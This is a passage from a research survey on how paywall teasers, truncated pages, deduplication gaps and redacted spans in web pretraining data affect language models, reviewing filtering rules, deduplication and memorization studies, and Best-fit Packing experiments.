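- The classifier sees only a page's address and text. If extraction has stripped the subscription notice and the teaser happens to end with a full stop, the page looks like a short but complete article.
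- The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens, so it cannot see where a very long page breaks off.

The last two omissions concern silent gaps at the end of a text. Marked gaps are much easier to detect, so the 0.9% is probably a better estimate of marked gaps than of silent ones.

Incomplete pages probably make up a larger share of pages than of tokens. If they average 150 words and all other pages average 900, then 0.9% of the words corresponds to about 5% of the pages. The share of pages is the better measure here, because each page gives the model one example of how a text ends, regardless of length.

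The library teaser should be compared with other news reports, which make up 9% of the same text. If every page in the "Truncated" class were a news teaser, the same assumed lengths would give six teasers for every ten complete reports, and 37.5% of news openings would be followed by a cut. The real share should be lower because the class also contains galleries, video pages and login pages from other kinds of site, but the classifier also misses teasers that look complete. A subscription notice could therefore follow a news opening rarely or fairly often.

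*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a newer dataset from the company Essential AI, labels 23.6 billion web documents and allows a finer count. It reuses the "Truncated" format and adds a set of labels for missing content, which distinguish cut-off text from missing images, missing tables and "click here" references to things that are not on the page. Another label marks text that is hard to follow because key context is missing, which is close to the loss of grounding context. The labels are public, so anyone with enough computing power can count how often each occurs and compare news sites with other sites.

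Such a count would still depend on how well a model can judge what a page lacks. Essential AI compared several models' labels with reference labels, using an agreement score where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model it selected scored 0.85 for page format but only 0.66 for missing content. A smaller model trained on the selected model's labels then labelled the full dataset. Each document can have at most two labels for missing content, so the labels for a page with several defects may not cover all of them.

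Labelling software introduces new cuts, which a careful count has to exclude. Wettig and colleagues shortened long pages to 50,000 characters before giving them to the Llama model, and added a hint that the text had been cut. *propella-1* (2026), a labelling scheme that separates fragments from complete texts, can also receive documents with a tag at the end indicating that an earlier processing step shortened them. The labelling model has to ignore that cut and judge only the visible text.

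Neither Wettig and colleagues' formats nor the missing-content labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* identify redacted text. A court ruling with "[REDACTED]" in place of a witness's name would count as a legal document or a transcript. Searching an open training set for "[REDACTED]" would give a rough count, but it would include pages that only discuss redaction and miss other placeholders, such as "[NAME]", and black bars lost during text extraction. Pages from study sites that hide answers are even harder to count, because a homework question scraped without its answer can look exactly like one from an ordinary worksheet.

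## Curation experiments: removing boilerplate, duplicates and cut-off lines

Dataset builders rarely try to remove incomplete pages, but some of their cleaning rules delete unfinished sentences and "read more" lines. Several teams have trained models on the same web text with and without such a rule. These tests come closest to an experiment on teasers, although each rule also removes much other text, and some rules hide gaps in pages or create new ones.

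### Rules that catch unfinished text

The builders of C4, one of the training sets in Longpre and colleagues' audit, kept only lines that end in a closing punctuation mark, according to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues' *The FineWeb Datasets*. This rule removes menus and buttons, but a line runs to the next line break and can be a whole paragraph, so the rule also deletes any paragraph that breaks off mid-sentence. If English-language teasers break off as often as the Nikkei previews in Ishihara and Takahashi's sample, the rule deletes the last paragraph of nearly all of them.

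The rules for Gopher, a language model DeepMind presented in 2021, apply to whole pages. They reject a page if more than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis. A newspaper's front page with twenty article openings that all end in an ellipsis would fail.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tried to remove the text of buttons and prompts. Their software edits any line of up to ten words that begins with "sign-in", ends with "Read more..." or contains "items in cart". If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, it discards the page. *Olmo 3* uses a similar rule, and *FLUX* (2026) extends the rule to lines that begin with "Subscribe now".

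FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face, uses a looser version of C4's rule. This version rejects a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and otherwise keeps every line.

A 100-word teaser of the library article might reach these filters as eight lines: a headline, five complete paragraphs, a sentence that stops at "was", and the words "Read more".

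| Rule | What the rule measures on this page | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | Headline, last sentence and notice lack closing punctuation | Deletes these three lines |
| Gopher | 0 of 8 lines end in an ellipsis | Leaves the page as it is |
| RefinedWeb | The notice is 2 of 102 words | Deletes the notice |
| FineWeb | 5 of 8 lines end in punctuation | Leaves the page as it is |

The teaser gets through all four filters. RefinedWeb's rule would discard a page of under 40 words, because "Read more" would exceed the 5% limit, but on longer teasers it only removes the sign that text is missing. C4's rule hides the gap more thoroughly, because the remaining five paragraphs read like a short, complete news item. In both cases, a model trained on such pages should learn to stop early rather than print a notice.

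### What FineWeb's tests of single rules measured

For each rule, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples of the filtered text, each about 28 billion tokens, and averaged their scores. They trained the comparison models on the same amount of text without applying the rule.

FineWeb first tested C4's filtering rules on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks a model to pick the right continuation of a passage from four options. The punctuation rule, which deletes unfinished sentences, raised the score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. C4's other rules together raised the score further and removed only about 7%. FineWeb therefore uses all of C4's rules except the punctuation rule.

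Teasers can account for very little of the punctuation rule's gain. Pages in the "Truncated" format make up 0.9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If C4's crawl had a similar share and the rule deleted all the text on those pages, that text would be only 3% of what the rule removed.

The researchers then designed 16 filters of their own and tested each one using the average score across eight benchmarks. The table below gives the three they adopted, along with a variant of the punctuation rule.

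| A page stays in the dataset if | Tokens removed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85% |
| As above, or if no line at all ends in punctuation | 5.82% | 42.72% |
| Few of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.47% | 42.78% |
| No more than about two-thirds of its lines are under 30 characters | 3.37% | 42.65% |

The paper shows the baseline only as a curve in a plot, so it gives no exact gain for each rule. The three adopted rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average by about 1%.

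Differences between individual rules are probably within the noise. Two filters on average line length, identical except for their thresholds of 56 and 40 characters, scored 42.93% and 42.03%, the highest and lowest scores of all the filters. The researchers report no error bars. The 0.13-point difference between the two punctuation rules is therefore almost no evidence about pages on which no line ends properly.

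A larger experiment would reduce the noise, but the benchmarks would still not measure withholding. HellaSwag compares the probabilities that a model gives to four supplied endings, and "Subscribe to continue reading" is not one of them. A model could give that notice ten times the probability of the correct ending and still be scored as correct, as long as the correct ending was more probable than the other three.

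These benchmarks also don't measure confabulation, for a related reason. The other seven also supply the possible answers, so the model cannot make up a surveyor's report. If it lacks the relevant fact, it still has to favour one option, and a lucky guess is marked correct. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks and tested the models without any post-training. A rule could therefore raise the average score while making a model either more or less likely to invent the rest of an article.

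### Comparing a teaser with its article

Deduplication changes how often each version of a text appears in the training data, which should affect a model's continuations more than a small change in quality would. The two main methods are document deduplication, which compares whole pages and keeps one from each group of near copies, and passage deduplication, which finds identical stretches of text anywhere in the collection and removes them from the pages where they appear. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) built a tool for each in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

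Their passage tool joins all documents into one sequence and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. Copies of the same passage end up next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated passage of at least 50 tokens.

The document tool breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes

similarity = runs that both pages contain ÷ distinct runs in either page

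A 100-word teaser has 96 runs of five consecutive words, and its 1,000-word article has 996. If no run repeats within the article, the two pages share 96 runs out of 996, a similarity of about 0.10. The similarity is low even though the article contains the whole teaser, because the measure also counts the text that the teaser lacks.

Comparing every pair of pages in a crawl would take too long, so Lee and colleagues and the FineWeb team both use MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints of the pages instead. With FineWeb's settings, two pages with similarity s match with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% for a similarity of 0.75 but about one in ten million for the teaser and its article. The teaser would have to include about 750 of the article's 1,000 words to reach 0.75.

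Copies of the teaser on different sites do match each other. If two of them end in entirely different four-word notices, they share 96 of 104 runs, a similarity of 0.92, and FineWeb's method finds the match more than 99.9% of the time. Deduplication would therefore reduce a thousand teasers and a thousand full copies to roughly one of each.

Removing copies can also lower the quality of what remains. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated FineWeb's 96 crawls against each other, starting with the newest. The oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text. In one crawl from 2013, the remaining 10% contained more adverts and incoherent keyword lists than the removed text, and a model trained on it performed worse. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which produced better models. They did not examine teasers, but a procedure that favours unusual pages could easily change the ratio of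 teasers to full articles.

### Repeated text and copied output

C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee and colleagues still found one 61-word sentence of garbled advice about wedding decorations repeated 61,036 times. The largest group of near copies in C4 contained 250,933 pages.

Duplicates were more common in RealNews, a collection of news articles, than in C4. Near copies made up 13.63% of documents in RealNews, compared with 3.04% in C4, and repeated passages made up 19.4% of tokens, compared with 7.18%. Many of the near copies were the same article on several news sites with slightly different formatting. In another news dataset, two reports were identical except that one opened with a place name and the other with the initials of a news agency.

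To measure the effect on models, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a different version of C4. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data.

| Version of C4 | Copied tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
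| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Deduplicated by document | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Deduplicated by passage | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Both methods cut copying by a factor of roughly six to fourteen, and the models predicted new text about as well as before, or better. The original model copied much more when prompted with the start of a page. Given the first 32 tokens of a page with near copies in the training data, it closely reproduced the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models copied less, but they also copied more often when prompted with such pages than with unique ones.

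*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) retested these models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization. It also points out that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that doubling the number of copies of a text in the training data more than doubles how often a model generates it. This superlinear relationship complicates the frequency argument, under which texts should appear in a model's output in the same proportions as in its training data. A notice that appears word for word on a million pages may come out more often, relative to rarer wordings, than its count suggests. However, the finding concerns how often models reproduce particular sequences, so we can infer little from it about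 whether a model would generate a notice or an invented ending after a specific teaser.

Standard deduplication also removes very few short notices. "Subscribe to continue reading" is far below the 50-token minimum for a repeated passage, and document deduplication does not remove it because the teasers above it differ. But if a long subscription offer with prices and conditions appeared identically on two pages, passage deduplication could delete it and leave the teasers without a notice.

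Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, provide evidence that models retain boilerplate despite deduplication. They studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on a deduplicated text collection. A sequence counted as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The researchers then divided these sequences into three groups:

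- Recitation covers sequences with at least six duplicates. In ordinary language, these are largely web boilerplate, religious texts and software licences.
- Reconstruction covers predictable patterns that a model can continue even if it has never seen the exact sequence.
- Recollection covers everything else, mostly rare text. Its share of memorized sequences grows with model size, from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

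Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every size. A fixed subscription notice is a likely candidate for it.

A notice in which only the newspaper's name and price change looks more like a template, and a model could rebuild it for a newspaper that never appeared in its training data. The study did not test such templates, and its reconstruction group includes only repeated phrases, such as "Go Go Go", and numbered sequences. Even the smallest models continued these nearly as well as the largest, but filling in the right newspaper's name may be harder.

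### How passage deduplication creates new gaps

Document deduplication keeps both the library teaser and the full article, but passage deduplication finds the 100 words they share. Penedo and colleagues removed every copy of such passages when they built RefinedWeb. With that method, the full article would begin at word 101, perhaps with "She said the roof was the deciding factor", and nothing would mark the missing text. Training on articles with unmarked gaps like this probably teaches a model to make claims without support.

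Removing repeated passages can also leave gaps in the middle of a page. If two newspapers print the same 60-word statement from the mayor, both reports may lose the statement and keep the reactions to it. Penedo and colleagues warn that these cuts can break text off mid-sentence and leave it disconnected. They also found that the cuts shortened documents, so short documents reappeared in a collection after earlier filters had removed most of them. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), which collects text in languages with little training data, had the same problem and discarded documents that had become too short. Lee and colleagues add that attributions are often duplicated across documents, so removing repeated passages could remove only the attribution, and a model could then learn the content without it.

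RefinedWeb's builders compared three ways of handling repeated text. They cut the repeated passage, dropped the whole document containing it, or used loss masking, which lets the model read the passage without being trained to predict it. They trained models with a billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and averaged the scores on three benchmarks. Without deduplication, the average was 43.51%.

| Treatment of repeated passages | Library teaser | Full library article | Average score |
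| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the passage | At most the notice remains | Loses its first 100 words | 47.24% |
| Mask the passage | At most the notice is a training target | Complete, but the opening is not a training target | 45.84% |
| Drop documents that are more than 20% repeated | Removed | Complete | 47.97% |
| Drop documents with any repetition | Removed | Removed | 47.77% |

Masking scored 1.4 points lower than cutting, although it leaves every article intact and should have scored higher if disconnected text did serious harm. However, masked tokens counted towards the 30 billion, so the masked model had less text to learn from. This alone could explain its lower score, and the comparison can't separate this effect from any effect of disconnected text. Penedo and colleagues call the differences between the treatments insignificant in their main text, but report in an appendix that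 masking did systematically worse.

A paywalled page can stay in the training data even when its teaser is masked. The software discards pages with fewer than 20 unmasked characters, but the notice "Subscribe to continue reading" has 29. The model would have the teaser as context but learn to predict only the notice, so the page would teach it almost nothing except to withhold text.

The 20% threshold works well for teasers. It removes the teaser, which is almost entirely repeated text, and keeps the whole article, because the shared opening is only a tenth of it. This treatment also had the highest score, by a small margin. RefinedWeb still cut passages instead, because dropping documents would have left it short of its target of five trillion tokens. Dropping also can't help if the full article is behind a server-side paywall, since the teaser then has nothing to match.

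FineWeb tested passage removal on a larger scale. One version kept only one copy of every repeated line, which removed 77.8% of tokens. Another did the same for repeated blocks of three lines, which removed 80.9%. Models trained on either version performed worse than models trained with FineWeb's ordinary document deduplication. The new gaps inside documents may have contributed. But models also performed worse when FineWeb kept just one page per web address, a method that leaves no such gaps. Losing so much text, or losing the more popular pages, could explain all three results.

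### Text extraction and cleaning by language models

Software removes most of the boilerplate when it extracts the main text from a page, before any of these rules run. Common Crawl's ready-made plain text contains many menus, so RefinedWeb and FineWeb both used a program called Trafilatura to extract text from the original pages instead. In FineWeb's test, models trained on the Trafilatura text were clearly better.

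Newer pipelines use small language models to extract the main content of a page. *AICC* (2025) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that labels each part of a page as main content or not, and a 7.3-trillion-token corpus built with it. *Dripper* (2025) compared text from a small extraction model with text from Trafilatura, using the same processing after extraction. The average score over 13 benchmarks was 1.08% higher with the small model's text.

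A subscription notice is not part of an article's main content, so a better extractor should remove more of these notices and leave more gaps with nothing to mark them. The benchmark averages would not show this, but it could still matter. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), models trained on text from different extractors had similar average scores, even though the extractors kept different parts of the web. The choice of extractor made a large difference, however, on tasks that depend on particular page elements.

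Language models can also clean the extracted text line by line. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers used a language model to label lines by quality, then trained a smaller classifier to label a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. GPT-2 models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag with up to 25% less data. The study had not yet compared this filtering with removing the same amount of text at random.

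*UltraX* (2026) has a model write editing commands for each page. The model is instructed to delete login walls entirely, strip "Subscribe" and "Sign up" prompts, and keep text when in doubt. It is to delete a whole document only if the document has no informational value. The library teaser has some informational value, so a model that follows these instructions would strip the notice and keep the text above it. The instructions do not cover sentences that break off.

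Cleaning by rewriting carries another risk, because a model that rewrites a teaser might invent the missing ending. The invention would then be in the training data, and the next model would learn it as fact. *ReScraper* (2026) rewrites some pages that it would otherwise delete. The rewritten pages are on average shorter than the extracted originals, so long invented endings are probably not typical, though some pages could still have them. Rewriting also accounts for only a small share of the tokens the pipeline removes. Extraction removes 58% of tokens and deletion another 6 percentage points, while editing and rewriting remove about one point each.

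### The closest thing to a test of teasers

No published experiment appears to isolate teasers or other stubs. The closest is *Unlocking Latent Value* by Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026). They built on the labels of *Essential-Web v1.0*, which include one for missing content, and trained models on subsets of web pages that share a single label. They did each screening run twice, with different random seeds, using 42.8 billion tokens per run.

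They then combined the five most useful kinds of label: educational level, reasoning depth, the mental effort a page requires, the type of knowledge it contains and how long its information stays current. Missing content was not among the five. The researchers used page format, which includes "Truncated", to describe their data but not to filter it. Their benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so even if they had filtered truncated pages, they would have learned little about invented endings.

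One of their filters probably removes many teasers as a side effect. It keeps only "completely evergreen" pages, such as how-to guides, and it improved results in mathematics and programming. Of the highly time-sensitive pages, 88.9% are news or editorials. But the filter removes complete news reports along with the teasers, so news openings in the remaining pages may be followed by a notice just as often as before.

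Many research groups could afford a direct test. FineWeb's builders trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 processor hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1,100 hours per model. If truncated pages make up 0.9% of the text, a 28-billion-token training set contains about 250 million tokens of them. Researchers could train one model on that set and another on a version that replaces the truncated pages with complete ones, keeping the mix of subjects the same. They could then give both models the openings of articles published after the training data ended and count how often each prints a notice, stops or invents the rest.

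## Pretraining experiments with documents cut in two

Ding and colleagues, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, ran a matched comparison on documents cut in two. Unlike teasers, these documents are cut when model builders join all documents and split the stream into equal sequences. Filling the sequences differently avoids most of these cuts without changing the text, so two models can train on the same words and differ mainly in how many documents they see in pieces.

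### Best-fit Packing

Builders join and chop because it wastes no space. If each document had a sequence to itself, the software would have to fill the rest with padding, which are empty tokens that teach the model nothing. Most web documents are much shorter than a sequence, so most of the computing power would go on padding. Ding and colleagues' method, Best-fit Packing, fits several whole documents into each sequence instead:

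1. Split any document that is longer than a sequence into pieces of full sequence length, plus a remainder.
2. Sort these pieces and all the other documents from longest to shortest.
3. Put each one into the sequence with the least free space that can still hold it, and start a new sequence if none can.

The paper's example has a sequence length of 8 tokens and five documents, here called A to E, with 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens.

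| Sequence | Joining and chopping | Best-fit Packing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 8 tokens of A | First 8 tokens of A |
| 2 | Last 6 of A, first 2 of B | All of B, 1 padding token |
| 3 | Last 5 of B, first 3 of C | Last 6 of A, all of D |
| 4 | Last 2 of C, all of D and E | All of C and E |

Joining cuts documents A, B and C, while packing cuts only A, which is too long to fit in one sequence. On RefinedWeb with 2,048-token sequences, joining produced about 260 million sequences and packing produced only 6,253 more. Packing a billion documents took three hours on a single processor thread.

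### A toy model that loses one token

To show why cuts might do harm, Ding and colleagues analysed sequences of zeros and ones. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token matches the first with probability p, so the first token is the grounding context for all the others. Model A trains on whole sequences, and model B trains on sequences with the first token cut off. Both have unlimited data and fit it perfectly.

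Take p = 0.8 and give both models a complete sequence that begins with 0. Model A correctly predicts another 0 with probability 0.8. Model B has never seen a first token together with the tokens that depend on it, so it treats this 0 as an ordinary later token, which matches an unseen first token only 80% of the time. On that assumption, the next token is 0 if both tokens match the unseen one or both differ from it:

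0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The average penalties are then

model A: −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500

model B: −0.8 ln 0.68 − 0.2 ln 0.32 = 0.536

Model B's loss is about 7% higher. The difference is about 8% for the next token and then shrinks towards zero, because the later tokens increasingly reveal what the first one was. It shrinks more slowly if p is closer to 0.5. In ordinary text, a cut would therefore matter little if the lost information soon comes up again, and would matter for longer if the remaining text is only loosely related to it.

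Model B's input contains the right information, but the model relies on it too little. If the cuts had removed the ends of the sequences instead, model B would have learned the correct 0.8 for every position it was trained on. The toy model exaggerates the damage, though, because it cuts every sequence, while many real documents stay whole even when documents are joined.

### Results of the full-scale comparison

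Ding and colleagues trained two pairs of 13-billion-parameter text models on 500 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, one pair with sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other with 8,192. They also trained a pair of 7-billion-parameter code models on 300 billion tokens. In each pair, one model trained on joined text and the other on packed text.

Code gives the clearest measure of unsupported content, because software can check whether a program uses a name it never defines. The code models wrote 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Packing reduced the share of solutions with an undefined name from 5.10% to 2.41% on HumanEval and from 9.52% to 3.97% on MBPP. It also raised the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a HumanEval problem worked from 35.28% to 40.57%.

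The text models improved most on tasks that depend on a supplied text or instruction:

| Test | Joined, 2,048 | Packed, 2,048 | Joined, 8,192 | Packed, 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD: answer questions from a passage | 53.86% | 61.61% | 59.19% | 61.57% |
| NQ-Swap: follow a passage altered to contradict known facts | 45.62% | 51.03% | 47.07% | 50.04% |
| MemoTrap: follow an instruction that conflicts with memorized text | 35.58% | 41.56% | 37.61% | 40.28% |
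| SummaC: faithfulness of news summaries | 32.77% | 39.55% | 48.89% | 49.65% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last, for summaries at 8,192 tokens. NQ-Swap tests the claim about grounding context most directly, because a model that ignores the passage and answers from memory gets the question wrong.

Packing also affected the length of the summaries. With 2,048-token sequences, the joined model wrote 4.89 sentences on average when asked for three, and the packed model wrote 3.13. Ding and colleagues don't test why. One possible reason is that when a document is cut, its end-of-text token comes in a later sequence, after a fragment without the opening, so the joined model is trained on fewer complete documents. Teasers might have the opposite effect and teach a model to stop too soon.

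The two kinds of model did not differ significantly on many other tests, so a benchmark can fail to detect this kind of damage. These tests include Natural Questions, where a model can often answer from memory even though it has a passage, and one-sentence news summaries at 2,048 tokens. They also include HellaSwag, which FineWeb's builders used to test C4's cleaning rules. At 2,048 tokens, the HellaSwag scores were 75.43% for joining and 75.31% for packing.

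Ding and colleagues suggest that models still learn common facts because these appear in many documents, but can miss a rare fact when a document containing it is cut. The evidence for this is weak. When fewer documents were cut, scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test with more rare facts than its easier counterpart, rose from 43.94% to 46.67% at 2,048 tokens, but the smaller gain at 8,192 tokens was not significant.

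### Separating the cuts from unrelated text

The two models in each pair also differed in whether they could use other documents in the same sequence to predict the next token. The joined model could, so its predictions for the library article might draw on a recipe and a game review. The packed model was trained with document masking, which, unlike loss masking, hides the other documents in a sequence from the model. The gains could therefore have come from removing unrelated text rather than from avoiding cuts.

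Ding and colleagues trained a third text model on joined sequences with document masking. The table shows the average for each kind of task at 2,048 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Training method | Perplexity | Reading comprehension | Following the context | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joined | 9.64 | 46.71% | 40.60% | 12.16 |
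| Joined, with masking | 9.53 | 47.92% | 42.41% | 11.79 |
| Packed, with masking | 9.53 | 48.92% | 46.30% | 13.14 |

Masking accounts for all of the improvement in perplexity and slightly more than half of the gain in reading comprehension. Avoiding cuts accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in following the context and all of the gain in summaries, which masking alone made worse. The researchers did not repeat this check for code, so masking may explain part of the fall in undefined names.

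Results at different sequence lengths are further evidence that cuts do more harm than unrelated text. *Dataset Decomposition* (Pouransari, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that documents in RefinedWeb average 598 tokens. Joining makes about one cut per sequence, or about 29 cuts per 100 documents with 2,048-token sequences and 7 with 8,192-token sequences. Longer sequences therefore mean fewer cuts per document but more unrelated text in each sequence. If unrelated text were the main problem, packing should have helped more at 8,192 tokens, but the gain on SQuAD was 7.8 points at 2,048 tokens and 2.4 at 8,192. The gains on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap also shrank.

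Unrelated text in a training sequence can also do harm. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and tested masking the other documents in a sequence, without Best-fit Packing. Masking reduced average perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41 with 2,048-token sequences and from 9.07 to 8.08 with 8,192-token sequences. With the longer sequences, the share of trivia questions answered correctly from memory also rose from 8.0% to 11.0%.

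Later results are mixed. In *KORMo* (2025), a project to build an open Korean model, masking raised the average benchmark score from 43.38% to 44.48%. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that masking considerably helped an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters, but made little difference on average when each document began with its web address. The paper suggests that the address helps the model cope with unrelated text. In *Optimizing Training with FlashAttention varlen*, McCormick (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy's experiments with nanochat, a small open-source language model project, suggest that unrelated text may not matter much in practice.

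Text from other documents in the same training sequence can even help a model if it is related. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, gave existing models further training on encyclopedia articles, then asked questions that required facts from several of them. Before answering, a model had to name the relevant articles and recall their content from memory. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters named the right article, it still got the content wrong 31% of the time after training on one article per sequence, compared with 14% for two articles and 44% for ten. In a smaller model, most of the gain in answer accuracy disappeared when the researchers turned masking on. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that masking helps when documents are unrelated, but that models trained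 repeatedly on related news articles do better without it.

These studies provide little evidence about the effects of cuts themselves, but they suggest that a neighbouring document can sometimes supply missing context. For example, if two reports on the library vote share a training sequence and the second is missing the explanation of a remark, the first may supply it.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

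Pouransari and colleagues repeated the packing comparison with models of about 1 billion parameters and 8,192-token sequences. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were 51.5% for joined text, 52.4% for joined text with masking, and 52.7% for packed text with masking. Elsewhere in the paper, repeated runs of the same setup varied by about 0.3 points, so the difference between the two masked setups could be chance. Reading comprehension rose more with packing, from 42.8% to 44.6%. The experiment therefore supports a benefit from packing on tasks that rely on a supplied passage, but not a general benefit. The arithmetic above also implies a small effect for sequences this long.

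In another experiment by Pouransari and colleagues, however, cutting text up seemed to help. They took unbroken runs of 8,192 tokens, cut each into eight pieces and shuffled the pieces. Models trained on the pieces scored on average 2.6 points higher on the standard benchmarks than models trained on the whole runs, although the words were the same and seven of every eight pieces had lost the text before them. They attribute the gain to most of the benchmark questions being short, which suits models trained on short sequences. Reading comprehension generally improved with longer sequences, and models trained only on short sequences scored close to zero when they had to find an answer among documents longer than those sequences. The average benchmark score can therefore rise even if a model gets worse at using distant context.

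Models trained on text that was naturally 1,024 tokens long did better still, by 0.9 points. Missing context could explain some of that difference, but so could subject matter, since long documents cover different topics from short ones.

Developers disagree about how much cuts matter in pretraining. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, calls random truncation "a good data-augmentation strategy", meaning a good way to add variety to the training text. The developers did not use Best-fit Packing in pretraining, but they used it in a later stage to keep worked reasoning and collections of code files whole. By contrast, *EstLLM* (2026), which adapts existing models to Estonian, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) both adopted packing to avoid unnecessary cuts.

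### A test with only the endings missing

Joining documents produces missing beginnings and missing endings in equal numbers, so these comparisons don't show which does the damage. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a small test that comes closer to separating the two. The model's developers were worried about records of AI agents at work, which define the available software tools only at the start. If such a record is cut in two, the second half uses tools without their definitions.

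The developers compared joining with three alternatives. The first restarts a cut document from its beginning in the next sequence, so the model sees documents without endings but never without beginnings. The second replaces the unfinished part with padding, so the model sees neither kind. The third is Best-fit Packing. The developers then had the models write patches, which are code changes that fix a bug, and measured how closely each patch resembled the real fix and how often the models produced empty patches.

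| Method | What the cuts remove | Similarity to the real fix | Empty patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining | Beginnings and endings | 16.68% | 38.94% |
| Restarting the cut document | Endings only | 17.24% | 35.84% |
| Padding | Nothing | 16.86% | 34.44% |
| Best-fit Packing | Nothing | 17.82% | 36.26% |

Restoring the beginnings of documents reduced empty patches by 3.1 points, and restoring the endings as well gave no consistent further improvement. Padding produced slightly fewer empty patches than restarting, while Best-fit Packing produced slightly more than restarting. These results fit the view that missing beginnings do more harm than missing endings.

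The evidence is weak, though. The report gives no error bars, and when the developers told the models where the bug was, restarting did slightly worse than joining on both measures. Restarting also repeats the openings of long documents, so those openings get extra weight in training. How documents longer than a sequence were handled made a much bigger difference than anything in the table. With Best-fit Packing, empty patches fell to 25.01% when these documents were split into full-length pieces and to 24.34% when they were dropped.

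When neighbouring pieces of a long document overlap, the later piece regains some of the text before it, so overlap should help if missing context is the main problem. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) uses such overlaps and includes a case study in which they reduce hallucination caused by cuts. In the Qwen test, however, overlapping pieces did no better than separate ones, with 25.14% empty patches.

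An empty patch is the closest these experiments come to withholding. It doesn't show what a model would learn from a teaser, however, because even the unfinished documents in this test had no stop signal at the cut.

### From chopped sequences to incomplete web pages

The findings apply best to web text with an unmarked gap at the beginning or in the middle, such as an article whose opening was removed by passage deduplication. Training on these pages should make a model slightly more likely to contradict or go beyond a text that a user supplies. For example, when summarising an article that attributes a closure to a problem with the roof, the model might attribute it to a broken boiler.

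The size of the effect is much less certain. Joining documents into 2,048-token sequences makes about 29 cuts per 100 documents, but nobody has counted how many web pages lack a beginning or a middle. If such pages are far rarer than these cuts, their effect is probably far smaller. Ding and colleagues' experiment can't measure it, because both models in each text pair trained on pages from which RefinedWeb's builders had already cut repeated passages, and on any teasers the dataset contained.

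The results apply poorly to teasers. Cutting a document in two leaves the second part in the training data, whereas a server-side paywall keeps the hidden text out. The cut also adds no notice or end-of-text token, so unlike a teaser, it gives the model no example of stopping early.

The tests also differ from the teaser case. SQuAD and NQ-Swap supply the answer and check whether the model uses it. The library teaser leaves the answer out, so a model could score perfectly on both tests and still invent a repair bill when it continues the teaser.

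## Training experiments with masked and redacted spans

Redaction removes text from the middle of a document, whereas truncation removes its beginning or end. Researchers who redact their own training text can choose exactly which spans to remove. They can remove a span from the text the model reads, from the training loss, or from both.

### Three ways to hide a name

Suppose a court ruling mentions "the witness, Maria Lopez, a bus driver" and later refers to "the driver's route". A researcher who wants to keep the witness's identity out of a model can treat the words "Maria Lopez, a bus driver" in three ways:

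- Placeholder training replaces the words with a string such as "[NAME]" and treats that string like any other text, so the model learns to write it.
- Hidden-token training replaces the words with a special token and leaves this token out of the loss. The model can read that something is missing, but it never learns to write the token.
- Loss masking leaves the words readable and removes only their terms from the loss.

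The frequency argument predicts a different result for each treatment.

| Treatment | The model reads | Training target in the gap | Likely output at a similar gap | Basis for "the driver's route" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | "[NAME]" | "[NAME]" | Placeholder | Missing, but marked |
| Hidden token | Hidden token | None | Invented witness | Missing, but marked |
| Loss masking | The real words | None | Invented witness | Present |

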